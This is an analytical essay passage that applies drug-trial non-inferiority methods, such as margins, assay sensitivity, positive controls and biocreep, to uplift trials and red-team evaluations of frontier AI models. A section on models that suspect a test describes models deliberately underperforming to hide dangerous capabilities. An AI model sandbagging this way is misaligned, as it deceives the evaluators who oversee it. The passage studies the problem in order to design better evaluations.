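Other industries also estimate risks from scarce data. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses structured expert judgement for power plants (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes improving estimates with Bayesian networks, which connect many uncertain quantities so that new evidence about one updates the others.

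Avoiding numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. A company that decides a model's help is not "significant" has also guessed how much harm it would cause, but nobody can see what the guess was. Murray and colleagues add that people can check a numerical prediction later. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, something in the model was wrong. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to set a smaller margin and revise it regularly, but not to go without one. It also makes the second digit of a figure like 1.6 unreliable.

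Gekker and colleagues recommend that evaluators judge results mainly by capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A margin derived from harm fits this advice because the experts argue about f and R while designing the test, before anyone judges the results.

### Laboratory success as a surrogate endpoint

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, as blood sugar did in trials of diabetes drugs. Success in an uplift trial is also a surrogate. It stands in for people's ability to cause an epidemic, which no one can ethically test.

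A post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence gives several reasons why a model that helps in a laboratory might not be dangerous. The test virus may be much easier to make than a deadly one. Most terrorists would have to work somewhere worse than a professional laboratory, and they would still have to get materials and plan an attack. The post suggests a more realistic trial in which novices get $50,000, a secure version of a garage laboratory and three months to do everything themselves.

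These points mostly suggest that laboratory success overstates the danger, which would make a failed test less alarming. A pass would be falsely reassuring if the model helped attackers by a larger ratio than it helped participants, which could easily happen. In Active Site's trial, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the models could not help participants get them. Suppose a model makes success in the laboratory 1.5 times as likely, and success at the remaining steps 1.5 times as likely too. Each increase is below a twofold margin, but together they make a successful attack 2.25 times as likely. An evaluator who tested only the laboratory work would have to divide the twofold margin by the estimated uplift on the other steps, which here gives 1.33.

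The length of the trial also matters. In the forecasts Righetti uses, about 85% of successes among science graduates would come from people who kept trying for at least six months, but Active Site's participants had eight weeks. A model might help persistent people more or less than impatient ones, and a short trial gives little evidence either way.

Most respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that success in the trial was strongly related to the ability to make an influenza virus, and less strongly related to the risk of an outbreak. These opinions give the surrogate some support, but they don't measure either relationship.

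Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how well uplift on harmless tasks predicts uplift on dangerous ones. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, based on standards in behavioural science. At that level, uplift on the harmless task explains only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous one, which is far too little to justify using the same margin for both. Researchers could set a higher standard and test it on pairs of harmless tasks, such as an easy virus and a harder one. They could also run separate trials of planning and laboratory work, so that less of the margin depends on guesses about untested steps.

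### Who should set the margin?

Developers may know more than anyone else about f, which is partly a matter of fact, but R is a decision about how many extra deaths or losses the public should bear. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions of this kind without any democratic mandate. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. He thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and society then decides how much to accept.

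In aviation, the regulator sets the limit rather than the aircraft makers. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies have mostly set their own limits, in vague terms. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored a framework with this wording at 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework doesn't define severe harm. Companies also often decide the scope of outside testing in biology, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

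Khlaaf and Myers West are right about R. A company that profits from releasing a model should not decide how much extra risk other people must accept, even if its staff are careful and honest. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company with a strict margin loses business to one with a looser margin. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum standard, which would leave any company free to be stricter.

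But regulators could not copy a number from another industry. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. Righetti's scenario of 14,000 expected deaths a year would easily pass, since that is fewer than 2 per million of the world's population. However, his figure is an average over many years without an epidemic and a few in which millions might die. Starr distinguished the risk to one person from the risk of a single event that kills many, and the second is the main concern for AI.

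California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These definitions specify how severe an event must be, but setting a margin also requires deciding how much of an increase in the probability of such an event is acceptable.

A regulator could also set two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Safety engineers commonly require risks between two such limits to be as low as reasonably practicable. For AI, if half of attempts used the model, tolerated increases of 10% and 50% would give margins of 1.2 and 2. A model that met only the larger margin could be released with extra safeguards.

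An outside body could still be slow, depend on the companies for information, or give in to pressure for a generous margin. Public panels, which some researchers recommend, would add legitimacy but would not help to estimate f. It would be sensible for a public body to set R after consulting widely, and for independent specialists to estimate the other quantities from the developers' data. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a good test of the result, which is whether different evaluators with the same evidence reach the same verdict.

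Until such a body exists, developers will keep choosing their own limits, but they could at least publish the increase in harm that each limit implies. Anthropic's 2025 limit of 2.8 times, for example, would allow 90% more successful attacks if half of all attempts used the model, and 18% more if a tenth did.

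## Assay sensitivity: whether the test could have detected the danger

Even a well-justified margin gives no protection if the test would have missed an increase of that size. An upper confidence bound accounts for chance variation, but not for broken software, careless grading or participants who never use the model.

Assay sensitivity is a study's ability to detect a real difference. The FDA's *E10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, a guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators agreed on in 2000, defines it as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The EMA uses much the same definition in its 2025 draft and warns that doubts about a trial's assay sensitivity can make a non-inferiority result impossible to interpret.

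Low sensitivity makes treatments look more alike than they are. This hurts a drug's maker in a superiority trial, where it hides a good drug's benefit, but helps the maker in a non-inferiority trial, because an inferior drug can look close enough to the old one to pass. A superiority trial that finds a difference has shown that it could detect one. A non-inferiority trial can succeed without showing this, since two useless drugs will look as similar as two good ones.

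If some participants in the model group don't use the model, enlarging the trial can make a dangerous model more likely to pass. Suppose that 20% of people succeed at a task without the model and 40% succeed with it, so the true uplift is 20 points, and that the margin is 15 points. If everyone in the model group uses the model, it passes less than 1% of the time. If only half use it and the rest succeed at the 20% baseline rate, the measured uplift falls to about 10 points. The model then passes about 8% of the time with 50 people per group, 21% with 200 and 74% with 1,000, because a larger trial estimates the diluted uplift more precisely, and that uplift is below the margin.

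The FDA points out that companies have less reason to prevent such mistakes in a non-inferiority trial. They still want to avoid noise, such as imprecise measurements, because it widens the confidence interval, but mistakes that shrink the difference help them. An AI developer that wants a pass has the same incentives. Precise grading helps it, but good elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that bring out a model's full ability, may make a pass less likely.

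### Antibiotics for illnesses that often clear up anyway

*Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2007) gives the example of vancomycin, an antibiotic that has cured many infections. If researchers compare a new antibiotic with vancomycin in patients whose bacteria have become resistant to vancomycin, they may conclude that the two drugs are equally effective when neither works.

The FDA had a similar problem with antibiotic trials for several common illnesses. Its 1992 advice set the margin at 10 percentage points if the better drug in the trial cured more than 90% of patients, 15 points if it cured 80% to 89%, and 20 points if it cured 70% to 79%. The margin therefore widened as the cure rate fell, and the rule did not account for how many patients would have recovered without treatment.

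Many people with bacterial sinusitis, middle-ear infections or flare-ups of chronic bronchitis recover without antibiotics. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of sinusitis patients recover on a placebo and 78% on an antibiotic. With a 20-point margin and 150 patients per group, the placebo would pass as non-inferior to the antibiotic about two times in three. Fleming notes that the FDA approved more than a dozen antibiotics for each of the three illnesses after generations of non-inferiority trials. He warns that some of these drugs may not help these patients but still cause side effects and encourage resistance.

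The FDA dropped the sliding margins in 2001. In October 2003, members of its advisory committee said sinusitis trials should show superiority to a placebo, according to the Pink Sheet's *Sinusitis Trials Should Use Superiority Instead Of Non-Inferiority Design*.

In April 2004 the FDA approved telithromycin, an antibiotic sold as Ketek, for sinusitis, bronchitis flare-ups and pneumonia. The agency's then head, von Eschenbach (2007), told Congress that advisers had judged it about as effective as the antibiotics it was compared with in trials. The FDA had disregarded a safety study of about 24,000 patients because the maker had failed to detect clear problems with the data. It relied instead on other trials and on reports from countries where the drug was already on sale.

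Reports of liver failure followed, and by September 2006 the agency had identified 13 US cases, or about one for every 435,000 prescriptions, according to the FDA's *Safety Synopsis for December 14-15, 2006 Ketek Advisory Committee* (2006). This was three to four times the reporting rate for two other antibiotics, though such reports are too incomplete to show how often liver failure actually occurred.

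A risk that small may be worth taking to treat pneumonia, which can kill. For sinusitis and bronchitis flare-ups, nobody could weigh the risk against the benefit, because the trials left the size of the benefit uncertain. The FDA's advisers voted 16 to 3 to keep the approval for pneumonia and recommended removing the other two uses, as MDedge reported in *FDA Panel Would Strip Ketek of Two Indications*. The FDA removed them in February 2007 because it judged that the balance of benefits and risks no longer supported them. Telithromycin may still have helped some sinusitis patients, but the trials could not show whether it did.

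The case led members of Congress to ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, to examine the FDA's use of non-inferiority trials (FDAnews' *Ketek Prompts Lawmakers to Question FDA Clinical Trial Protocols*). GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) found that 43 of 175 applications for new drugs included such trials, and that the FDA had become more cautious about accepting them. The FDA's *Antibacterial Drug Products* (2010) concluded that the agency could not define a margin for any of the three mild illnesses because no one had a reliable estimate of how much antibiotics helped, so companies would have to show superiority instead. The FDA continued to accept non-inferiority trials for more serious infections, including pneumonia, where it could estimate the benefit.

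### Adding a third arm

A drug company can avoid much of this uncertainty by running a three-arm trial of the new drug, an existing drug and a placebo. If the existing drug beats the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the new trial was able to detect an effect. If it doesn't, finding that the new drug performs about as well as the existing one is little evidence that the new drug works.

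Three-arm trials are often unethical because some patients go without an effective treatment. The EMA suggests that one may be justified if the illness is short or progresses slowly and a limited period on placebo does no lasting harm. Without a placebo arm, the company must argue indirectly, by showing that similar trials have reliably detected the existing drug's effect and that its own trial enrolled similar patients and ran equally well.

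The FDA's advice on side effects suggests that an uplift trial needs another control besides its untreated group. If a company compares a drug with a placebo to show that the drug doesn't cause a particular side effect, it can interpret similar rates only if it knows the trial would have detected the side effect had the drug caused it. The FDA therefore recommends that such a trial ordinarily include a drug that does cause the side effect, although a good record of detection in similar trials is sometimes enough.

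The counterpart in an uplift trial is a group that receives help already known to work, which could come from the expert tutor in the previous section. In the invented results below, each group has 150 people, 10% of the baseline group succeed, the margin is 10 percentage points, and earlier studies suggest that the tutor should add about 30 points.

| Uplift from the tutor (95% interval) | Uplift from the model (95% interval) | Conclusion |
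|---|---|---|
| 30 points (21 to 39) | 2 points (−5 to 9) | The model passes, and the trial could detect help |
| 15 points (7 to 23) | 2 points (−5 to 9) | Doubtful, because the trial found only half of the tutor's expected effect |
| 3 points (−4 to 10) | 2 points (−5 to 9) | No verdict, because the trial missed help that should have been obvious |

Without the tutor group, all three trials would have produced the same passing result. Active Site's laboratory trial had no tutor group, so it is hard to know whether any kind of help would have let many more novices finish in eight weeks.

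The extra group can be small. With 150 people in the baseline arm, 40 people with a tutor would be enough to detect a 30-point effect about 95% of the time, though measuring it precisely would take more. The researchers should use a harmless task, as Active Site did, so that the tutor doesn't teach a dangerous skill.

### How an AI evaluation can miss a capability

The FDA lists six faults in running a trial that can hide a difference between treatments. Each has a rough counterpart in an uplift trial.

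| Drug trial | Uplift trial |
|---|---|
| Patients don't take the drug properly | Participants barely use the model |
| The patients enrolled respond poorly to the drug | Participants don't know how to use the model well |
| Patients take other medicines | People in the baseline arm use another AI model |
| Most patients recover on their own | Most people succeed without the model |
| Some patients don't have the disease | The task doesn't require the dangerous skill |
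| Assessors expect everyone to improve | Graders expect everyone to do about equally well |

The long virus-design exercise in the study by Zhang and colleagues had a version of the fourth fault, because everyone received the paper containing the key method.

The EMA prefers measured quantities to yes-or-no outcomes because they usually reveal differences more easily. In an uplift trial, this means recording how far each participant got and how long each step took, as well as whether they finished. Active Site found hints of uplift in this kind of data. But a margin set on an intermediate step still needs some link to harm.

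When a model works alone, a low score may reflect the setup rather than the model's ability. The model may have refused the task, lacked a suitable tool or run out of computing budget. For example, a model might complete 70% of a set of hacking tasks with a standard setup and all of them with tools built for it.

An evaluator who set a limit of 80% and used only the standard setup could pass a model capable of a perfect score. Adding tasks would not correct the mistake. A standard setup may be the fairest way to rank models, but a safety evaluator needs to know what a capable attacker could get from the model, including by building tools for it.

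The FDA advises companies to consider whether a treatment that looks weak was given at too low a dose. An evaluator can check for a similar problem by running a model at several computing budgets. If the model solves 10% of tasks at one budget, 16% with ten times as much and 22% with a hundred times as much, its score is still rising, so 22% is a poor estimate of the most it can do. If the score stays at 10%, the model may have reached its limit, or it may lack a tool that more computing cannot replace.

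### Correcting the bound for missed successes

If evaluators know the share s of real successes that a test records, they can correct the upper bound on the success rate by dividing it by s. This works because the recorded rate is s times the true rate.

Suppose a model fails all 72 tasks in a test. The upper limit of the 95% interval for its success rate is 5%. If the test records only half of true successes, that limit rises to 10%. With a margin of 8%, the result would change from a pass to inconclusive.

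| Share of true successes recorded | Corrected bound |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 80% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% |

The share s is itself an estimate. Suppose the evaluators give their grader 20 attempts that they know to be successful, and the grader accepts 10. The 95% interval for s then runs from 27% to 73%, and dividing a bound of 5% by the lower end raises the bound to about 18%. If the grader instead accepts 50 of 100 known successes, the bound rises to about 13%. Using the unfavourable end of both intervals resembles the FDA's fixed-margin method, and is cautious for the same reason.

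In an uplift trial, the effect of missed successes depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. If the grader misses half of the successes in both groups, a true uplift of 20 percentage points will appear as 10. The ratio of the two success rates stays the same on average, but the estimate is less precise because fewer successes are counted.

A lenient grader can badly distort the ratio of success rates with and without the model. Suppose that 5% of people succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it. If the grader also accepts one in ten failed attempts, the recorded rates are 14.5% and 23.5%, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.6. The difference between the rates hardly changes, falling from 10 percentage points to 9. Evaluators therefore need to check their graders with known failures as well as known successes.

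### Positive controls

A positive control is a case known to have the capability or effect, included to show that the test can detect it. The tutor group is one example. For tests of a model alone, evaluators can use several kinds of positive control, each of which checks a different part of the test.

To check whether a test could have detected a dangerous capability, evaluators can ask a human expert to do the task with the same tools. If the expert fails too, the task may be impossible as set, or the grader may be rejecting good answers. Evaluators can also run a model already known to have the capability, to check whether the software lets a model use it. Or they can train a model to have a harmless skill that it shows only in some circumstances, then have other evaluators, who don't know about the skill, try to find it.

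A successful positive control shows only that the test can detect that particular case. A trial that detects a 30-point uplift from a tutor may still miss an uplift of 10 points. When the margin is 10 points, a weaker control would be a better check, such as written instructions that should add about 10 points. Similarly, a skill that researchers recently planted in a model may be much easier to find than one that the model acquired gradually in training and combines with hundreds of others.

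For the highest thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-2, there may be no suitable model, in which case evaluators have to use human specialists instead. In Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, graders could not reliably tell experts from generalists, either because the model had closed the gap between them or because the exercise was a poor test of expertise. Adding expert and generalist teams without the model would have helped show which explanation was right.

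Despite these limits, a positive control usually takes little effort compared with the rest of an evaluation, and a failed one is very informative. I would give little weight to a low score from a test that had never produced a high score.

### Separating dangerous models from safe ones

A test also needs negative controls, because a test that finds danger in every model is as uninformative as one that finds it in none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate the strength of the evidence when a test finds nothing.

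Let q₁ be the probability that a procedure produces the harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the probability that it does so if the model is acceptable. A dangerous model gets through one run without showing the behaviour with probability 1 − q₁, and an acceptable model with probability 1 − q₀. If n independent runs all find nothing, that result is more likely from an acceptable model than from a dangerous one by a factor of

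[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]ⁿ

Kaur takes the base-2 logarithm of this factor to express it in bits, and calls the number of bits per run the procedure's discrimination. A factor of 2 is one bit, and a factor of 8 is three bits.

The table gives the factor for some illustrative procedures. The first three rows use Kaur's rates, and the last row is an addition.

| Finds the behaviour in a dangerous model (q₁) | In an acceptable model (q₀) | Factor after one clean run | After five |
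|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | about 59,000 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.9 | 25 |

The first three procedures have the same success rate against dangerous models, but their clean runs provide very different amounts of evidence. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as not. One clean run lowers the probability that it is dangerous to 10% with the first procedure and 40% with the second, but leaves it at 50% with the third. The procedure in the last row finds the behaviour in only half of dangerous models, yet a clean run of it is stronger evidence of safety than a clean run of the second or third.

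This is why a high attack success rate, which red teams often report, doesn't by itself make a procedure good. That rate corresponds to q₁, and without q₀ nobody can tell how much evidence a clean result provides. A skilled procedure can also provide far more evidence per run than a fixed list of prompts, but a run here means one complete, independent attempt by a red team. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply, has completed one run.

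To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build models with known capabilities for this purpose but almost never publish how often their procedures detect those capabilities. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If there is no good estimate of q₀, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, which gives a lower limit on the strength of the evidence.

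In practice, both rates depend on what evaluators count as dangerous. If they count instructions found in any textbook, a red team will succeed against nearly every model, and q₀ will be close to q₁. Better questions would help more than extra runs. Evaluators could choose problems that earlier, acceptable models failed to solve, and check that people with the dangerous skill can solve them.

### Models that suspect a test

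All of this assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises that it is being tested might behave more cautiously, refuse more often or deliberately underperform.

Deliberate underperformance is not just hypothetical, according to Kaur, and it weakens a clean result even if the positive control worked. Suppose a procedure detects a control model 90% of the time and wrongly flags an acceptable model 10% of the time. If it detects a dangerous model as often as the control, a clean run is 9 times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. If the dangerous model hides the behaviour half the time, the procedure detects it only 45% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. Repeating the test may not help, because a model that hides the behaviour whenever it suspects a test can do so in every run. Combining several tests doesn't help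 either if the model responds to all of them in the same way.

The effect of suspecting a test on a model's behaviour is also hard to measure. The natural check is to compare the model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 480 of 500 runs, only 20 runs remain for comparison. Even if it behaved well in all 20, its rate of bad behaviour when unsuspicious could be as high as 17%. Those 20 runs may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter or easier.

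Evaluators can make tests more realistic and include a control model that also tends to recognise tests. For capabilities, they can train the model further on the task and see whether its score rises unusually fast, which may suggest that it already had the skill. None of these checks gives a reliable correction factor like s. If evaluators have good reason to think that a model is underperforming, they should treat its low score as inconclusive, even if the interval is narrow.

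### Refusals, dropouts and people who don't use the model

Even a well-designed test loses some data because participants leave, software crashes and some people never use the model they received. Whether the model passes can depend on which participants the analysis includes.

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in the group to which the researchers assigned them, whatever they did afterwards. If some people given the model don't use it, the measured uplift is diluted. A per-protocol analysis can reduce this dilution by including only people who followed the rules and stayed to the end, but it loses the benefit of random assignment because the people who remain in each group may no longer be comparable.

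Suppose the baseline and model groups each have 100 people. In the baseline group, 10 succeed and 30 give up, while in the model group, 25 succeed and 10 give up. The full analysis gives success rates of 10% and 25%, an uplift of 2.5 times. A per-protocol analysis, which leaves out everyone who gave up, gives rates of 14% and 28%, an uplift of 1.9 times. The second figure is lower because it leaves out the benefit of the model keeping struggling people in the trial.

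Fleming prefers the full analysis even in non-inferiority trials, and argues that researchers should protect its sensitivity by preventing dropouts and protocol violations. The EMA also wants the analysis to include nearly all randomised patients and generally advises against per-protocol analyses.

A contaminated baseline arm, in which some people secretly use the model or an equally good one, dilutes the uplift further. Suppose the true uplift is 20 points, and 80% of the model arm and 20% of the baseline arm use a model. If users and non-users are otherwise alike, the full analysis will measure 60% of the true uplift, or 12 points. In a very large trial, the interval might run from 10 to 14 points, and the model would pass if the margin were 15 points. Dividing by 0.6 to correct for the dilution gives about 17 to 23 points, and the model would fail.

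That correction keeps the groups intact, but it requires good records of who used what, and people who break the rules may not admit it. It also assumes that being in the model group affects success only through use of the model. Supervising the baseline arm and checking its computers would be better than relying on the correction.

### Deciding what the test should measure

Whether to make such a correction depends on what the evaluators want to know. Drug regulators ask companies to define this in advance as an estimand, a precise statement of the effect a trial is meant to estimate. It specifies the population, the treatments, the outcome and whether to compare groups by a difference or a ratio. It also specifies how to handle intercurrent events, such as a patient stopping the drug, which occur after treatment begins and affect the outcome or its meaning.

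The table applies three common strategies to an uplift trial.

| Strategy | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy: count the result regardless of the event | How much more often people succeed when offered the model, whether or not they use it |
| Hypothetical: estimate the result had the event not happened | How much more often they would succeed if everyone offered the model used it and nobody else did |
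| Composite: make the event part of the outcome | How much more often they succeed without giving up, with anyone who gives up counted as a failure |

When participants who are given the model don't use it, the hypothetical strategy is usually the most relevant to a safety decision, because a determined attacker with a helpful model will probably use it. The EMA similarly warns that a treatment-policy analysis may hide that a drug is weaker if patients taking it use more additional medicines. It also advises against the treatment-policy strategy when patients switch to the other group's treatment, as happens when someone in the baseline arm uses the model.

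Hypothetical results depend on assumptions about things that did not happen, so evaluators should publish the full analysis alongside them and explain any large difference. If only the full analysis passes, a cautious evaluator would call the result inconclusive.

Refusals raise the same question when a model works alone. Suppose a model receives 200 tasks, solves 10, fails at 130 and refuses 60. The margin is a 10% success rate.

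| Treatment of refusals | Success rate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 5% | 2% to 9% | Pass |
| Leave them out | 7% | 3% to 13% | Inconclusive |
| Count them as successes | 35% | 28% to 42% | Fail |

A refusal counts as a failure if the evaluators want to know what the released model will do for an ordinary user, but as missing data if they want to know what it could do once someone gets past its safeguards. Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have solved those tasks about as often as the rest. But it may refuse the most dangerous tasks, and it could be unusually good or bad at those. It is sensible to repeat the 60 tasks with a version that doesn't refuse. Counting all 60 as successes is also a useful check, because if the model still passes, there is little reason to think the refusals changed the result.

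For other missing results, the EMA expects companies to choose methods that would be cautious if the new drug were worse. Some methods fill the gaps in both groups with typical results from one of them, which makes the groups look more alike. Evaluators planning the analysis of an uplift trial should assume that the model may be dangerous, and avoid giving dropouts from the model group the baseline group's success rate.

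Counting crashed runs as failures lowers a model's score, while leaving them out can raise it, as it did for Beam's DNA test. Evaluators can reasonably rerun a task if the crash had nothing to do with it. A model that runs out of time may need a larger budget. Evaluators should write these rules into the plan, along with how many crashes and refusals they expect, because the EMA cautions that no analysis can make up for a badly run trial. If they expected one run in fifty to crash and one in five does, they should fix the software and repeat the test.

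## Baselines that change over time

A sensitive test can still mislead if the comparator has changed since the margin was set. Drug companies run this risk because they rely on trials that may be decades old. For AI evaluators, the comparator can change within months as search engines and rival models improve.

### The constancy assumption

A margin taken from old studies depends on the constancy assumption, which is that the comparator performs as well now as it did then. Suppose a drug once cured 10 percentage points more patients than a placebo and now cures only 4 points more. If the margin is 5 points, half of the old effect, a new drug could pass a comparison with the old one even though it is worse than a placebo.

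Bacterial resistance can change a drug's effect, but the effect can also vary from trial to trial when the disease has not changed. Fleming lists differences in the patients, their other treatments, how faithfully they take the drug and how researchers define the outcome. One antifungal drug successfully treated 49% of patients in one trial but only 30% in the next, because the researchers defined persistent fever differently.

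Regulators compensate for changing baselines mainly by demanding a stricter margin. The EMA expects this whenever a company plans a trial in patients who differ from those in the old studies. It also suggests leaving out older studies if better general healthcare has since made bad outcomes rarer.

Fleming uses a trial of the blood thinner bivalirudin, in patients having blocked heart arteries opened, to show how much allowing for differences between trials can change the margin. The new trial had more low-risk patients than the earlier ones, different supporting drugs and a looser definition of a heart attack. A margin that preserved half of the existing treatment's effect, and allowed only for chance, would have let the odds of a bad outcome rise by 30%. The FDA's fixed-margin method reduced that to 19%. The trial's upper bound on the increase was 32%, so bivalirudin failed to meet either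 margin.

He also criticizes the method for basing its allowance on how imprecise the old trials were, when a broken constancy assumption causes bias. If those trials were very large, the method makes almost no allowance, even though the drug's effect may have changed just as much.

An uplift trial has its own baseline arm, so it doesn't need old data to compare the arms. It may still rely on earlier studies for other values, such as the effect of an expert tutor used as M1 and the human scores that serve as benchmarks. For example, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has been collecting the human scores for Anthropic's RNA test since 2018, and skilled people may do better on that task today with better software.

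Stored scores from older models can also become unfair baselines when test conditions change. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, outside services for searching gene and protein databases limited the model's requests during one long virology task, and the model could not carry out three subtasks. It scored 0.79, against 0.82 for the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not consider the gap meaningful. Running Opus 4.7 again under the same limits would have shown how much of the gap came from them.

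### Biocreep

Even if every comparator performs as expected, a series of non-inferiority trials can gradually lower the standard for approval, which statisticians call biocreep. Drug B may be slightly worse than drug A but within the margin, and drug C, tested against B, may be slightly worse than B. After enough generations, regulators could approve a drug that is no better than a placebo.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated successive drug trials. In each simulated history, a first drug beat a placebo, and then ten new drugs went through trials one after another. Each new drug had to preserve half of the current standard's effect, and it replaced the standard only if it looked better. They ran 1,000 histories for each set of assumptions and counted those in which an ineffective drug won approval.

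When each drug's effect stayed constant, this happened in at most 6% of histories, and in many settings it never happened. When the share of patients who could benefit from such drugs was set to shrink from 95% to 45% over the series, the maximum rose to 16%. Larger trials cut the 6% to 1% but the 16% only to 10%, because a larger sample does not correct for a comparator that has become less effective.

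In a variation closer to AI development, the researchers made each new drug slightly worse, on average, than the current standard, instead of drawing new drugs from a fixed pool. In one setting, the share of histories with an ineffective drug rose from zero to 23%.

*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) counts a drug as harmful if it loses too much of the standard's effect, even if it still beats a placebo. By that definition, the risk of bio-creep can be great even when constancy holds, and the study recommends always comparing new drugs with the best available treatment.

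There is little sign that biocreep has happened in practice. FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010) reported that government auditors found no evidence of it in the FDA's approvals. Soonawala (2010) pooled published non-inferiority trials and found that new treatments did about as well as standard ones on average, although the typical margin allowed a 31% higher risk of a bad outcome. That average could be too favourable if failed trials went unpublished. Beryl and Vach's *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (2011) reduced this problem by starting from trial registers. It included results for 63 of 74 completed trials, and the average effect slightly favoured the new treatments.

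Non-inferiority margins have probably done little to keep successive treatments from getting worse. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) used the margins of 174 trials to calculate what would happen if 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the standard. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed would be worse. So patients have been protected mostly because new drugs tend to be about as good as old ones.

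Developers build each new model to be more capable than the last, and dangerous capabilities usually improve along with useful ones. The changes therefore mostly go in one direction, so AI evaluators can't expect them to cancel out, as small gains and losses in drugs tend to do.

### When web search includes AI

In many uplift trials, participants in the baseline arm can use only the internet. That used to mean finding sources with a search engine and reading a lot of them. Once search engines answer questions with a language model, these participants have an AI assistant too.

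In a hypothetical example, 5% of novices succeed at a task with plain web search, and the success rate with each new model is 1.2 times the rate with the previous one. Search engines in this example include a model two releases behind the newest.

| Release | Success with the model | Success with current search | Ratio to current search | Ratio to plain search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
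| 2 | 7.2% | 5.0% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8.6% | 6.0% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 10.4% | 7.2% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 12.4% | 8.6% | 1.4 | 2.5 |

With a margin of 1.5 and trials large enough that chance can be ignored, every release passes when compared with current search, but the third and all later releases fail when compared with plain search. Someone reading only the first set of results would think nothing had changed since the second release, even though the share of novices who succeed had grown by more than 70%.

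Banning AI tools from the baseline arm helps only if participants comply. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants cross over to the other group's treatment, the chance of a false finding of non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Researchers should at least record which search tools participants used and whether those tools included AI, because "internet only" baselines may differ substantially between trials from different years.

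### Models compared with their predecessors

If a developer compares each model only with the previous one, every model can pass while the total increase keeps growing. With a margin of 1.25, five passes in a row allow roughly a threefold increase (1.25⁵), and ten allow more than a ninefold increase.

A model exactly at the margin would rarely pass, so a real series should stay below these limits. But a model that adds only 10% would pass easily in a large enough trial, and ten such models in a row would multiply the success rate by 2.6. Releases also come quickly. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. With a margin of 1.25, those three steps would allow the success rate to almost double in seven months.

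Uncertainty also accumulates. Suppose that five separate trials each find no difference between a model and its predecessor, with an upper bound of 1.25. Combining their errors gives an upper bound of about 1.65 for the whole series, so the five trials together would not rule out a 50% increase.

Coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, are a close parallel from medicine. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns of biocreep when manufacturers test each generation of stents only against the previous one, often with margins that allow more than a 50% relative increase in bad outcomes.

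Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 relies heavily on comparisons with other Claude models. Because Sonnet 5 did not extend the company's capability frontier, Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks, without expert red teaming or an uplift trial. It judged Sonnet 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 and repeated the conclusion it had reached for Opus 4.8 on CB-2. For automated AI research, it argued that its analysis of the more capable Mythos 5 "bounds the case" for Sonnet 5.

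The argument from Mythos 5 is the stronger of the two. Sonnet 5 scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research, often by a wide margin. If Mythos 5 is below the threshold, then Sonnet 5, a clearly weaker model, is too, and the accepted level of capability does not rise. The argument depends on the verdict on Mythos 5 being right.

"Comparable to Opus 4.8" is looser, because Anthropic did not say how large a difference would still count as comparable. Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on virology questions with images (0.45 against 0.47) but better at predicting which virus shells would assemble, at least when it had to rely on its own reasoning. Limiting capability also does not fully limit harm, because a weaker model can add risk if it is cheaper and more people use it.

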